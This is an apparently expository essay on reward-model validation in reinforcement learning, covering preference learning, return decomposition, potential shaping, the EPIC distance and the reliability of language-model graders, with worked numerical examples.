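# Validating learned reward models against ground truth, and when no ground truth exists

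## Reward models, graders and the argument for trusting them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that rates what it did, and changes its behaviour to get higher rewards more often. A programmer can usually write the reward as a formula in a game or a simulator, but nobody can do this for many real tasks. For those tasks, researchers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict how good the behaviour is, and use its predictions as the reward. A grader does the same job for the essays, code and answers that language models produce.

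If a reward model is wrong, a program trained on it learns the wrong behaviour. One way to check is to pick a simulated task with a true reward, hide that reward during learning, and compare it with the learned one afterwards. It is much less clear whether passing this check gives any reason to trust a model that grades essays, because no formula exists for an essay's true reward.

### States, actions, policies and returns

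Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* is a small simulated task from a software library for reinforcement learning. A cart moves along a frictionless track with a pole hinged to it, and the aim is to keep the pole upright. At every time step, the learning program, called the agent, receives the state, which consists of four numbers: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. The agent then chooses one of two actions, pushing the cart left or right.

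A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. It can be "push towards the side the pole is leaning" or a neural network that takes in the four numbers and outputs a probability for each push.

Every step gives a reward of 1. The attempt, or episode, ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from vertical, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, so a policy that drops the pole at step 40 has a return of 40 and a perfect one has a return of 500. Researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the perfect episode has a discounted return of about 99 and the 40-step episode about 33. Training changes the policy to increase its average return.

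### Sparse and delayed feedback

Cart Pole is a convenient task because it gives a reward at every step. If a person had to watch the cart and rate it instead, the feedback would be sparse, since nobody would rate more than a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of steps.

Feedback is delayed if the simulator gives no reward until the episode ends and then returns a single number, such as 137. The undiscounted return is the same as it would have been with a reward at every step, but the agent cannot tell which of the 137 pushes made the pole fall. One remedy, return decomposition, trains a model to divide the final score among the steps. Feedback can also be both sparse and delayed, as when a surgeon scores one recorded operation in fifty, with a single mark for the whole operation.

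*Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation* (2026) compares several kinds of feedback on five robot-surgery tasks, such as picking up a needle. Policies trained with the sparse reward alone succeeded 12.3% of the time on average. The paper's own method uses a vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, to judge which phase of the task the robot has reached and when it got there. Policies trained on that feedback succeeded 75.2% of the time. When the true phases replaced the model's judgements, the figure was 88.6%. Policies trained on four other substitutes for the missing feedback succeeded between 27.9% and 52.1% of the time. Substitute rewards can therefore differ widely in how much they help, so each one needs to be tested.

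### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

People find it easier to pick the better of two clips of a moving robot than to give clips consistent scores out of ten. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a training method on such choices in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches two clips of the policy acting in a simulator, each one or two seconds long, and picks one, calls them equal, or skips the pair. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a number to every step, and the sum of these numbers over a clip is the clip's total, R.

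The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, turns two totals into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

In one clip of the cart, clip A, the pole hardly moves, and in another, clip B, it swings towards the 12-degree limit. If a half-trained reward model gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. The loss (the penalty that training is meant to reduce) is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the person picks A, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if the person picks B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of these losses over all the recorded comparisons. A choice of A pushes it to widen the gap between the two totals, and a gap of 2 would give a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13.

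This probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. Totals of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73, so comparisons can reveal differences in reward but not its overall level. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

The policy learns from the reward model's scores while a person compares new clips from the improving policy, and the reward model keeps training on the person's choices. With this process, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the simulator, and the reward model scored the rest.

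Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robotics tasks that already had a reward function. They hid this function from the agent, trained the agent on comparisons between clips, and measured the resulting policy's return under the hidden reward. In some runs they replaced the person making the comparisons with an oracle, a source that returns the true value for any case. Their oracle was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 700 comparisons, the policies performed nearly as well as those trained directly on the true reward.

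They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Nobody had a reward function for backflips, so the only way to check the result was to watch the videos and judge whether the robot was doing what they wanted. They point out that this second situation, where no reward function exists, is the one in which the method would be useful.

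### Graders of AI outputs

A language model has a policy too. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the reward is a single score given when the answer is finished. To learn such a score, developers can use two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, gives the same Bradley-Terry formula as Christiano and colleagues, with a prompt and answer in place of each clip.

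A scorer trained in this way outputs only a number. Developers can also skip the training and use a prompted judge, a general-purpose language model asked to rate an answer or choose the better of two. They can give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria such as "states the correct dosage" or "mentions the main side effect", and add up the marks. Rubric training uses that total as the reward.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the language-model judge as a function that takes the item being judged, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer known to be correct. It returns a score, a ranking or a label, perhaps with an explanation. Developers use that output to measure models, to create data, and as a reward or other feedback in training.

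How a score was produced makes no difference to the policy being trained, so "grader" here means either a trained scorer or a prompted judge, with or without a rubric. Malik and colleagues rank both kinds together. Most of their test items offer one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing gets 25% of those right. The best trained scorer averaged 84.1 out of 100, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, averaged 79.5.

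Some tasks that graders score have a reference answer, such as a sum. Others have several right answers. Malik and colleagues include "Name a color of the rainbow", for which a good reward model should score all seven colours above any other answer without strongly favouring one. Essays and research plans have no list of right answers. These open-ended tasks matter more now because progress on them seems to be lagging. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. A grader that developers could trust would provide a training signal for open-ended tasks, but a bad one would train models to do the wrong thing.

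### Reliability and validity

People who set school exams have long distinguished two parts of trust in a measurement, reliability and validity. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) define reliability as getting the same result when the test is repeated, and validity as measuring what the test was meant to measure. Their example is a spelling test of ten words. Any two markers will agree on the score, so the test is reliable, but it is a poor measure of how well a pupil writes. They also imagine an AI marker that measures only the length of an essay. It would give the same essay the same mark every time, but it would reward padding.

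Chehbouni and colleagues explain that random error makes results vary between repetitions and affects reliability, while systematic error pushes results in a particular direction and affects validity. Averaging many readings shrinks random error but doesn't correct the length marker, whose readings are all off in the same way.

AI judges often keep the same verdict when a claim changes in a way that should alter it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Chen and colleagues made small edits to the claims. Some edits changed only the wording, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others changed the claim itself, for instance from "may improve performance in this basin" to an improvement in all basins, so the verdict should have changed. Human annotators decided which edits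 changed the claim. At the setting used to compare the judges, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the wording-only edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that changed the claim.

Using several judges does not necessarily help. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of AI agents working in a team. A judge was supposed to count the falsehoods each agent asserted, but it counted any statement that conflicted with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Labels from three capable judges, scored in the same way, reproduced the problem because the fault was in the question the judges had to answer.

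### The validation argument

The most common test of a learned reward is to look at what a policy trained on it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this test can make a good reward look bad, if training fails for an unrelated reason, or a bad reward look good. Suppose a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and the error doesn't show. If the way to A is blocked, the agent goes to C, the place the user likes least.

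They propose comparing the learned reward directly with the true one, without training a policy. The argument for trusting the learned reward on the basis of such a comparison has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Existence. There is a true reward, the ground truth that the learned reward is meant to predict. In Cart Pole it is 1 for every step.
2. Access. Researchers can read the true reward's values on cases they choose. In a simulator they call the reward function, which serves as an oracle.
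3. Comparison. Their measure of disagreement counts only differences that matter. If the learned reward is exactly twice the true one, for example, the same policies come out best, and the measure should show no disagreement.
4. Coverage. The cases they test include those that a policy optimised for the learned reward will reach. The set of tested cases, with their frequencies, is the coverage distribution.
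5. Consequence. If the measured disagreement is small, so is the regret, which is the true return lost by optimising the learned reward in place of the true one.

Conclusion: if the measured disagreement is in fact small, the learned reward can be optimised in this task.

In Cart Pole, if the best policy for the true reward balances the pole for all 500 steps and the best policy for the learned reward balances it for 430 on average, the regret is 70 steps. According to the argument, researchers can put a limit on that figure before they train any policy. Gleave and colleagues prove a theorem of this form for their own measure of disagreement, provided the coverage distribution gives enough weight to what the optimised policies will do.

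For an essay grader, the same argument requires that each essay have a true quality value and that someone can supply it for any essay the researchers pick. The measure of agreement between the grader's scores and the true values must be unaffected by a harmless change of scale but must change when different essays rank highest. The tested essays must include the kind a language model will write once it has been trained to score well, and close agreement on them must mean that little quality is lost. If all of this holds and the grader's scores closely agree with the true values, a developer can train a language model on those scores and expect good essays.

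## Learning step rewards from totals and comparisons

In a simulator, the first two premises of the validation argument, existence and access, are true by construction. Researchers can therefore hide the reward function, try to learn it from weaker feedback, and look up the answer afterwards. The experiment usually goes like this:

1. Choose a simulator whose reward function gives a number for every step.
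2. Hide those numbers from the agent.
3. Reveal something weaker, either the total for each episode or a choice between two clips.
4. Train a reward model on this feedback to predict a reward for each step.
5. Train a policy on the predicted rewards.
6. Run the policy and add up the hidden rewards that it earns.

Researchers often repeat steps 3 to 5 in a loop, so that the reward model keeps receiving feedback on the newest behaviour.

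Most of these experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator with a standard set of running, hopping and swimming robots. In *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) gave their agent only the total reward for each episode of up to 1,000 steps. The agent received zero at every step before the last, when it received the sum of all the rewards it would normally have received during the episode.

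Researchers could also compare the predicted rewards with the hidden ones on the same steps, but they often report only the policy's return from step 6.

Episode endings can also give away part of a task whose reward is meant to be hidden. In many MuJoCo tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over, so an agent that gets any positive reward per step will learn to stay upright, whatever the reward model has learned. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues removed these endings and added a penalty for falling to the hidden reward. The agent then had to learn about falling from the comparisons.

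### Return decomposition

Return decomposition trains a reward model on episode totals. For an episode with return R, the loss is

(R − Σ r̂(s_t, a_t))²

where r̂(s_t, a_t) is the predicted reward for the state and action at step t. If an episode has a return of 6 and the model predicts 1, 2 and 2 for its three steps, the loss is (6 − 5)² = 1. Training reduces the average of this loss over all the recorded episodes.

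This makes sense only if the return is a sum of step rewards. The distance a robot runs is such a sum, but a surgeon's overall mark for an operation may not be. In hidden-reward experiments the assumption always holds, because the researchers compute the return by adding up step rewards.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a neural network with a memory to predict, after every step, the episode's final return. The reward for a step is the change in that prediction. Suppose the network predicts 4 after the first step, 4 after the second and 9 after the third, and the actual return is 10. The three steps get rewards of 4, 0 and 5, and a correction of 1 at the end brings the sum to 10. Because the rewards always sum to the actual return, every policy has the same expected return as before, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the same policies remain optimal.

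These rewards don't have to match the hidden ones. In one of their test tasks, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two affect its score. If it goes up and then right, it loses 50 points immediately and gains 150 at the end. If it starts any other way, it gains 50 points immediately and nothing later. The true reward gives the 150 points at the last step, while an ideal RUDDER reward gives them at the start, when the agent makes the moves that earn them. A step-by-step comparison would count this as a large error even though the best policy is the same, so a fair comparison needs a reward distance that isn't affected by this difference in timing.

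On this task and two others with delayed rewards, Arjona-Medina and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed to reach 90% of the best possible return. RUDDER needed significantly fewer than every method they compared it with, and its advantage grew as the delay got longer. They then added RUDDER to PPO, a common training algorithm, on 52 Atari games. The combination learned faster than PPO alone on 32 games and finished with higher scores on 29. They also show that in Bowling, RUDDER assigns the new rewards to the moves that steer the ball into the pins. Bowling gives a reward only at the end of the episode, so there are no hidden step rewards to check these against.

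Ren and colleagues use randomized return decomposition (RRD) to avoid adding up a thousand predictions for every training example. RRD picks K steps at random from an episode of T steps and estimates the return by multiplying the sum of their predicted rewards by T/K. Ren and colleagues mostly used K = 64. If the 64 predictions add up to 32, the estimated return of a 1,000-step episode is 32 × 1000/64 = 500.

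The estimate is right on average, but it depends on which steps are in the sample. Ren and colleagues show that this variation adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

T² × (variance of the predicted rewards within the episode) × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

Training therefore favours smooth rewards, which vary little within an episode. If K equals T, the penalty is zero and the method is ordinary return decomposition. If K is 1, the penalty is largest, and each step gets an equal share of the return, averaged over the episodes in which it occurred. An earlier method, IRCR, divides the return in much the same way.

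In Ren and colleagues' MuJoCo experiments, policies trained with RRD generally earned higher returns than those trained with RUDDER, IRCR and two other methods. When they removed the penalty, the policies got worse on most tasks. They suggest that the smoother reward is closer to the true objective, but their evidence for this is the policies' returns.

Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, predict a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) for each step's reward, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. To train the model on one step, they draw a reward for every other step from its own bell curve and subtract all of these from the return. The remainder, r̃, is an estimate of what the step in question contributed. Its loss is

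ln σ + (r̃ − μ)² / (2σ²)

If the return is 6 and the draws for the other two steps are 2 and 2.5, the remainder is 1.5. If μ is 1, the error is 0.5, and the loss is lowest when σ is also 0.5. The model therefore learns a large σ for steps it predicts badly, which makes errors on those steps count for less. With σ fixed at 1 and no random draws, the method reduces to ordinary return decomposition.

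Xiao and Jiao tested this on six simulated robots against one baseline, RRD, and report higher returns on most of them. They used the true step rewards only to measure how strongly each reward correlates with the one before it. The correlation is 0.92 for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 0.01 for Reacher, a robot arm. They argue that their method helps most when this correlation is high, but they didn't train policies on any task where it is close to zero. Like Ren and colleagues, they judge the learned rewards by the policies' returns.

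### What totals leave open

A reward model can fit every recorded total perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose there are three kinds of step, with true rewards a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, and the recorded episodes are abc, aac and bbc. A model with a = 2, b = 3 and c = 1 gives these episodes totals of 6, 5 and 7, the same as the true rewards do.

| Episode | Recorded | True return | Rival's return |
|---|---|---|---|
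| abc | yes | 6 | 6 |
| aac | yes | 5 | 5 |
| bbc | yes | 7 | 7 |
| bbb | no | 6 | 9 |
| bcc | no | 8 | 5 |
| acc | no | 7 | 4 |

The rival has zero loss on the recorded episodes, as the true rewards do. But it ranks bbb above bcc, the reverse of their true order. If the agent can choose any three steps, a policy trained on the rival will choose bbb, which has a true return of 6. The best episode, ccc, has a true return of 9, but the rival gives it 3, the lowest score of any episode.

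Every recorded episode contains exactly one c. If the rewards for a and b both go up by t and the reward for c goes down by 2t, the total for such an episode stays the same, so every model of the form a = 1 + t, b = 2 + t, c = 3 − 2t fits the data perfectly. The true rewards have t = 0, and the rival model has t = 1. A million more episodes with one c each would not help to choose between them.

A single episode of a different kind, such as acc, would determine t. Its return is 7 − 3t, which is 7 under the true rewards and 4 under the rival ones. If researchers see a return of 7, t must be 0, and all three step rewards follow.

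Statisticians call a quantity identified if enough data of the available kind would determine it uniquely. The three recorded episodes identify the difference between a and b, but not the individual values of a, b or c. Replacing the two a's in aac with b's gives bbc and raises the return by 2, so b must be worth 1 more than a. In general, totals identify the value of a combination of steps only if adding, subtracting and scaling the step counts of recorded episodes can produce that combination.

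Preferring smooth rewards doesn't solve the problem. Of the models that fit the three totals exactly, the one whose rewards vary least within episodes has t = 0.5, so a = 1.5, b = 2.5 and c = 2. It gives bbb a return of 7.5 and bcc 6.5, which is still the wrong order. The penalty in RRD helps training settle on one model, but the totals are no evidence that the smoothest model is the true one.

In the actual experiments, the training loop protects against much of this error. When a policy trained on the rival starts to produce bbb, the simulator gives a return of 6 where the model predicted 9, and the next round of training corrects the model. RUDDER's end-of-episode correction acts even sooner, removing the extra 3 points as soon as the true total arrives. A high final return is therefore evidence that a reward model works when it has a steady supply of true totals, but much weaker evidence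 that it would work without them.

### Checking against the hidden step rewards

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examines the hidden step rewards. Its method, Diaster, cuts an episode in two at a random point and trains a network to score both parts so that the scores add up to the episode's return. The reward for a step is the episode's score up to and including that step, minus its score up to the previous step. A second network then learns to predict this difference from the current state and action alone.

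Lin and colleagues sampled steps from four MuJoCo tasks (Hopper, Swimmer, Walker2d and Humanoid). They plotted each step's predicted and hidden rewards on the same plot, against how far the robot moved forward in that step. The predicted reward rose almost steadily with forward motion. This is encouraging, since the hidden rewards in these tasks depend mainly on forward motion.

However, the plots allow only a visual check, and Lin and colleagues do not report the size of the error. The hidden reward also depends on more than forward motion. Christiano and colleagues mention that the standard MuJoCo tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces a robot applies at its joints. A reward model could miss this penalty entirely and still produce a rising plot.

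Lin and colleagues then compared policies on seven MuJoCo tasks. Diaster did better than RUDDER on all seven. It learned faster than IRCR and RRD on most of them, but was slightly behind both on HumanoidStandup, in which a robot has to get up from the ground.

In *Latent Reward*, Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a description of the task and had it write code that turns the raw state into about five features, such as a robot's height. A reward model then learned step rewards from these features with the return-decomposition loss. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the features had an average correlation of 0.53 with the hidden step reward, compared with 0.22 for the raw state variables. On a task in which six agents chase or flee from each other, the figures were only 0.12 and 0.01. These correlations show that the features contain useful information about the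 reward, but they don't measure how well the reward model used it.

On some tasks, Qu and colleagues found that policies trained on their learned reward earned more of the hidden reward than policies trained on the hidden reward directly. They think this is because the features cover things that the hidden reward leaves out, such as the robot's stability. If so, the learned reward was a better training signal because it differed from the hidden one. A high policy return can therefore show that a learned reward is useful for training, but not that it matches the hidden reward.

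### Comparisons made from a hidden reward

Christiano and colleagues ran the hidden-reward experiment with comparisons instead of totals. On the robot tasks, they used between 350 and 1,400 comparisons from their oracle program. With 1,400, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the hidden reward itself. The researchers attribute this to the reward model learning to give positive rewards to any behaviour that usually comes before high rewards, so the agent gets credit earlier. Giving credit earlier in this way is called reward shaping.

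They also paid contractors to make the comparisons, giving them a one- or two-sentence description of each task. On most robot tasks, a human comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as an oracle comparison. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked much better than the oracle's. Christiano and colleagues had asked the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", which helped it learn to walk. The hidden reward had a similar bonus for staying upright, but it didn't help as much.

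The second set of tasks was seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it has little to learn from. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their feedback did better than one trained on the true reward with a similar algorithm. In Qbert, however, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

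When training on human feedback beat training on the true reward, people were adding hints about how to reach the goal. These hints help training, but they make it harder to tell from the experiment whether the reward model recovered the hidden reward.

Christiano and colleagues also tried training the reward model on each clip's true total reward instead of on comparisons between clips. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better. They think this is because the size of the rewards varies so much that totals are hard to predict. On Atari, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

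In another variation, they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. The reward model fitted those early clips but captured only part of the true reward, and the policy kept changing until it reached situations the clips didn't cover. The results were sometimes bizarre. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots. This is an example of the abc problem in a real experiment.

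Researchers still use hidden rewards to generate feedback, because a program can produce thousands of labels cheaply and in the same way every time. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds:

- ratings of clips from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two clips
- demonstrations by an expert policy
- corrections, in which an expert policy improves on a clip
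- descriptions, which give the average reward of a group of similar steps
- comparisons between two such groups

The expert policies were trained on the true reward. For each of ten simulated tasks, including six MuJoCo robots and three driving tasks, Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback. They then trained a policy on each reward model, keeping the model fixed. This is a harder test than the usual loop, where new feedback during policy training can correct the reward model's mistakes.

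On three of the tasks, some kinds of feedback produced policies as good as the experts. On others, such as Ant and Swimmer, the policies were much worse than those trained on the true reward. Descriptions and comparisons between groups generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did best on Swimmer. Comparisons between clips, the standard method since Christiano and colleagues, were often no better than the alternatives.

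Metz and colleagues also compared the learned rewards directly with the hidden reward on held-out data. In the MuJoCo tasks, rewards learned from most kinds of feedback correlated highly with the hidden reward. Rewards learned from corrections and demonstrations did not, because that feedback depends on what the expert policy does and only indirectly on the reward.

However, the correlation between predicted and true rewards predicted policy quality poorly. On Ant, the correlation was high, but the policies fell well short of the expert. On Humanoid, the correlations were lower, yet the policies came close to the expert, particularly with demonstrations. Moderate noise in the feedback sometimes improved the policy while making the reward model less accurate.

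The Ant result is a problem for the validation argument, which assumes that close agreement leads to a good policy. The policy may have reached situations that the held-out data didn't include, correlation may be the wrong measure of agreement, or the training may have failed for an unrelated reason, as Gleave and colleagues warned. The Humanoid result is easier to accept, because different rewards can lead to the same good behaviour, and some harmless differences between them lower the correlation.

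Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, compare the rewards without training policies on them. Their method, EARS, is for tasks in which trying out policies is expensive or dangerous, such as setting lockdown rules in a pandemic. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agree on a few features that matter, such as the fraction of the population in a critical condition. EARS then creates imaginary outcomes by drawing random values for these features. A person or program chooses the better of two outcomes, and EARS learns each feature's weight from many such choices.

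Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulators of a pandemic, insulin treatment and motorway traffic, with two hidden rewards for each. They took 500 episodes from the simulator and ranked them once by the learned reward and once by the hidden one. Their score is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share put in opposite orders. It is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. The rival model in the abc example would score 1 on abc, aac and bbc, and −1 on the pair bbb and bcc.

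In the version closest to practical use, a language model reads a written description of the goals and makes the choices. For one of the insulin rewards, EARS scored 0.85 with a realistic description, while a reward function that a language model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. EARS also did better in most of the other cases, but for one of the traffic rewards it scored about zero and the directly written function scored 0.27.

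In another version, the choices come from the hidden reward. The hidden reward needs real simulator steps as input, so it can't score an imaginary outcome. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore fitted a substitute, which takes the features as input and imitates the hidden reward's ranking of real episodes. They fitted it on the same 500 episodes they used for the final score, so the scores in this version may be higher than they would be on new episodes.

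The EARS paper gives two reasons for not training policies. The first is that training would take a lot of computation, since an episode of the insulin task has 5,760 steps. The second is that ranking many varied episodes tests the whole reward function, while a policy's return depends only on the behaviour that the reward ranks highest. But that behaviour is what a policy will learn. The 500 episodes came from policies that were being trained on the hidden reward, and a policy trained on the EARS reward could end up doing something that appears in none of them, as the Pong agents did.

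## When two reward functions count as the same

The comparison rests on the premise that a measure of disagreement between a learned reward and the true one should count only differences that affect the policy. The obvious measure, the average gap between their values, can greatly overstate or understate that disagreement.

In Cart Pole, a learned reward of 100 per step instead of 1 is off by 99 each time, but it ranks all policies in the same order because keeping the pole up longer still earns more. If the true reward is 0.01 per step and the learned one is −0.01, the gap is only 0.02, but a policy trained on the learned reward will drop the pole as soon as it can. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point for any task. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes the order of policies, however large the gap becomes, while negating a tiny reward reverses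 the order even though the gap is small.

Correlation solves this problem, since it doesn't depend on scale and is −1 for a reward and its negative. But another harmless change can greatly lower the correlation.

### Potential shaping

With potential shaping, a programmer can add hints to a reward, such as a bonus for getting closer to the goal, without changing which policy is best. The programmer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s' by action a to

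R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

If potential is like height, the agent gets paid for climbing and has to pay when it comes down.

Suppose a robot starts in state A. It can go straight to C, where the episode ends, or go to B first. From B it can go on to C or back to A. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potentials are Φ(A) = 2, Φ(B) = 10 and Φ(C) = 0. For the move from A to B, the shaped reward is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7.

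| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 7 |
| A to C | 5 | 3 |
| B to C | 10 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | −8.2 |

The two columns have a correlation of only 0.09, but going through B is better than going straight to C by 4 under both rewards. Under the original reward, going through B has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going straight to C has a return of 5. Shaping lowers both returns by Φ(A) = 2, to 7 and 3.

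The same thing happens in every task. Over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, shaping adds

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term is zero if the episode ends in a state with zero potential, and it approaches zero if the episode goes on forever. The second term depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

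The penalty for leaving a state is essential. Suppose the programmer adds only a bonus of 7 for every move from A to B. Going through B to C now has a return of 7 + 9 = 16, but going back and forth between A and B forever has a return of about 37, so the robot never reaches C. Under the shaped reward, the same loop has a return of −2. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known bugs in reward design to bonuses that don't come from a potential. They also prove that potential shaping is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to preserve the best policy when nothing more is known about the task.

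Gleave and colleagues combine shaping with scaling to define when two rewards are equivalent. R_A and R_B are equivalent if, for some positive number λ and some potential Φ,

R_B(s,a,s') = λR_A(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Equivalent rewards have the same best policies wherever the agent starts and whatever its actions lead to.

This definition covers the difference in timing between RUDDER's rewards and the true ones if the state includes a record of the episode so far. The change in timing is then potential shaping, where the potential is the predicted return minus the reward already received.

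The definition also covers adding a constant to every reward, but only if the episode can't end early. In Cart Pole, where dropping the pole ends the episode, subtracting 2 from each step's reward changes it from 1 to −1, so the agent learns to drop the pole.

An essay grader scores each answer once, so the only shaping possible is to add a number that depends on the prompt. If the grader scores every answer to one prompt 3 points too low, the same answer still scores highest. But a correlation calculated on pooled answers to many prompts will count those 3 points as error.

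### EPIC

To ignore harmless differences, Gleave and colleagues compare rewards in two steps. They call the result the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison distance, or EPIC.

The first step removes the shaping. It replaces each reward with a canonical form, which is the same for all shaped versions of that reward:

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')]

Here E means an average, A is a random action, and S and S' are random states drawn independently. The second term is the average reward for leaving s', and the third is the average reward for leaving s. A high potential at s' raises the reward for arriving there but lowers the average reward for leaving, so the two effects cancel, and the same happens at s. The last term removes any constant added to every reward.

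The robot example shows the cancellation. The shaping by itself contributes 7 to the move from A to B. If all three states are equally likely, the average potential is 4. The average shaping for leaving B is then 0.9 × 4 − 10 = −6.4, for leaving A it is 1.6, and for leaving a random state it is −0.4. The canonical form of the shaping is

7 + 0.9 × (−6.4) − 1.6 − 0.9 × (−0.4) = 0

The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over the coverage distribution and turns it into the Pearson distance:

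D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance D is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation, and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. The square root makes small disagreements look larger. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.10, and the correlation has to reach 0.9998 before the distance falls to 0.01.

A simpler test is to correlate the returns of whole episodes. Shaping changes each return by an amount that depends on the starting state, so this works only if all the episodes start in the same state. Gleave and colleagues tried it on PointMass, a task in which the agent moves along a line from a random starting point. The test gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC gave a distance of less than 0.001.

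In a comparison of several rewards on a 3×3 grid, Sparse and Dense look very different, but the EPIC distance between them is 0 because Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse.

Two other rewards, Path and Cliff, are 0.27 apart, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. If every move goes where the agent intends, the best policy for both is to walk along the middle row, so someone who trained a policy on each and watched the results could wrongly conclude that the rewards were equivalent. Cliff has a penalty of 4 for falling off a cliff on one side of that row and a penalty of only 1 for walking on the other side. If the ground is slippery and the agent sometimes slides the wrong way, the best policy for Cliff is to accept the small penalty and keep away from the edge, which is not the best policy for Path.

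EPIC can distinguish Path from Cliff on dry ground because its formula leaves out the environment's dynamics, the rules that determine where each action leads. Gleave and colleagues left them out on purpose, because people may not know in advance where a policy will be used. A distance based only on the training environment could miss an error that matters only when the ground is wet.

### How small the distance has to be

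The limit on regret that Gleave and colleagues prove is for EPIC. If R is the true reward and D is its EPIC distance from the learned one, then

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖₂ is the typical size of the true reward, measured as its root mean square over the tested cases. K depends on how well the tests cover the transitions made by the two optimal policies, one for each reward. A transition is a state, an action and the next state. For every transition, K times its frequency in the tests must be at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time step. K is therefore large if the policies often make transitions that the tests rarely include.

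A 3×3 grid with five actions has 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 transitions, counting impossible ones such as jumping across the grid. If the tests cover all of them equally, each has a frequency of 1/405. An optimal policy may make a particular transition with probability 1 at some step, so K can be as high as 405.

Suppose every true reward is either 1 or −1, so that ‖R‖₂ is 1. Every policy's return is then between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so the regret can't be more than 2/(1 − γ). The theorem gives a limit of 16 × 405 × D/(1 − γ), or 6480D/(1 − γ). This is lower than 2/(1 − γ) only if D is less than 2/6480, about 0.0003, which requires a correlation above 0.9999998. With a correlation of 0.98, the theorem's limit is 324 times the largest possible regret.

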